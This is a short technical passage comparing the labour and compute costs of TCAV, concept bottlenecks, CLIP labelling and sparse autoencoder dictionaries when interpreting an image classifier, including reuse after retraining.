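To test one more concept with TCAV, the team needs 60 new pictures, which take ten minutes to collect, and 18 seconds of fitting with FastCAV. The hand-labelled bottleneck needs 10,000 new labels, which take 5.6 hours, and another round of training. With CLIP's labels, vetting one phrase and checking its labels takes less than three minutes. The sparse autoencoder may already have a named latent for the concept, in which case the team has no further work to do. If the dictionary missed the concept, inspecting more latents won't find it.

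A trained sparse autoencoder takes less computing than TCAV to apply to additional classes. With a linear head, calculating how every latent affects a new class requires no further passes through the network. TCAV can also reuse its concept vectors, but it needs gradients for the new class's images.

A dictionary can't always be reused on new kinds of images, because it can fail to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure the reconstruction error for each image and ignore the dictionary when the error is too high. This check needs no labels and little computing.

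If the team replaces its network, it can reuse TCAV's pictures and the bottleneck's labels and only has to repeat the computing. A sparse autoencoder's names, however, apply to only one dictionary. Even retraining the autoencoder on the same network can change the atoms, and the team then has to repeat the 13 hours of naming and checking.
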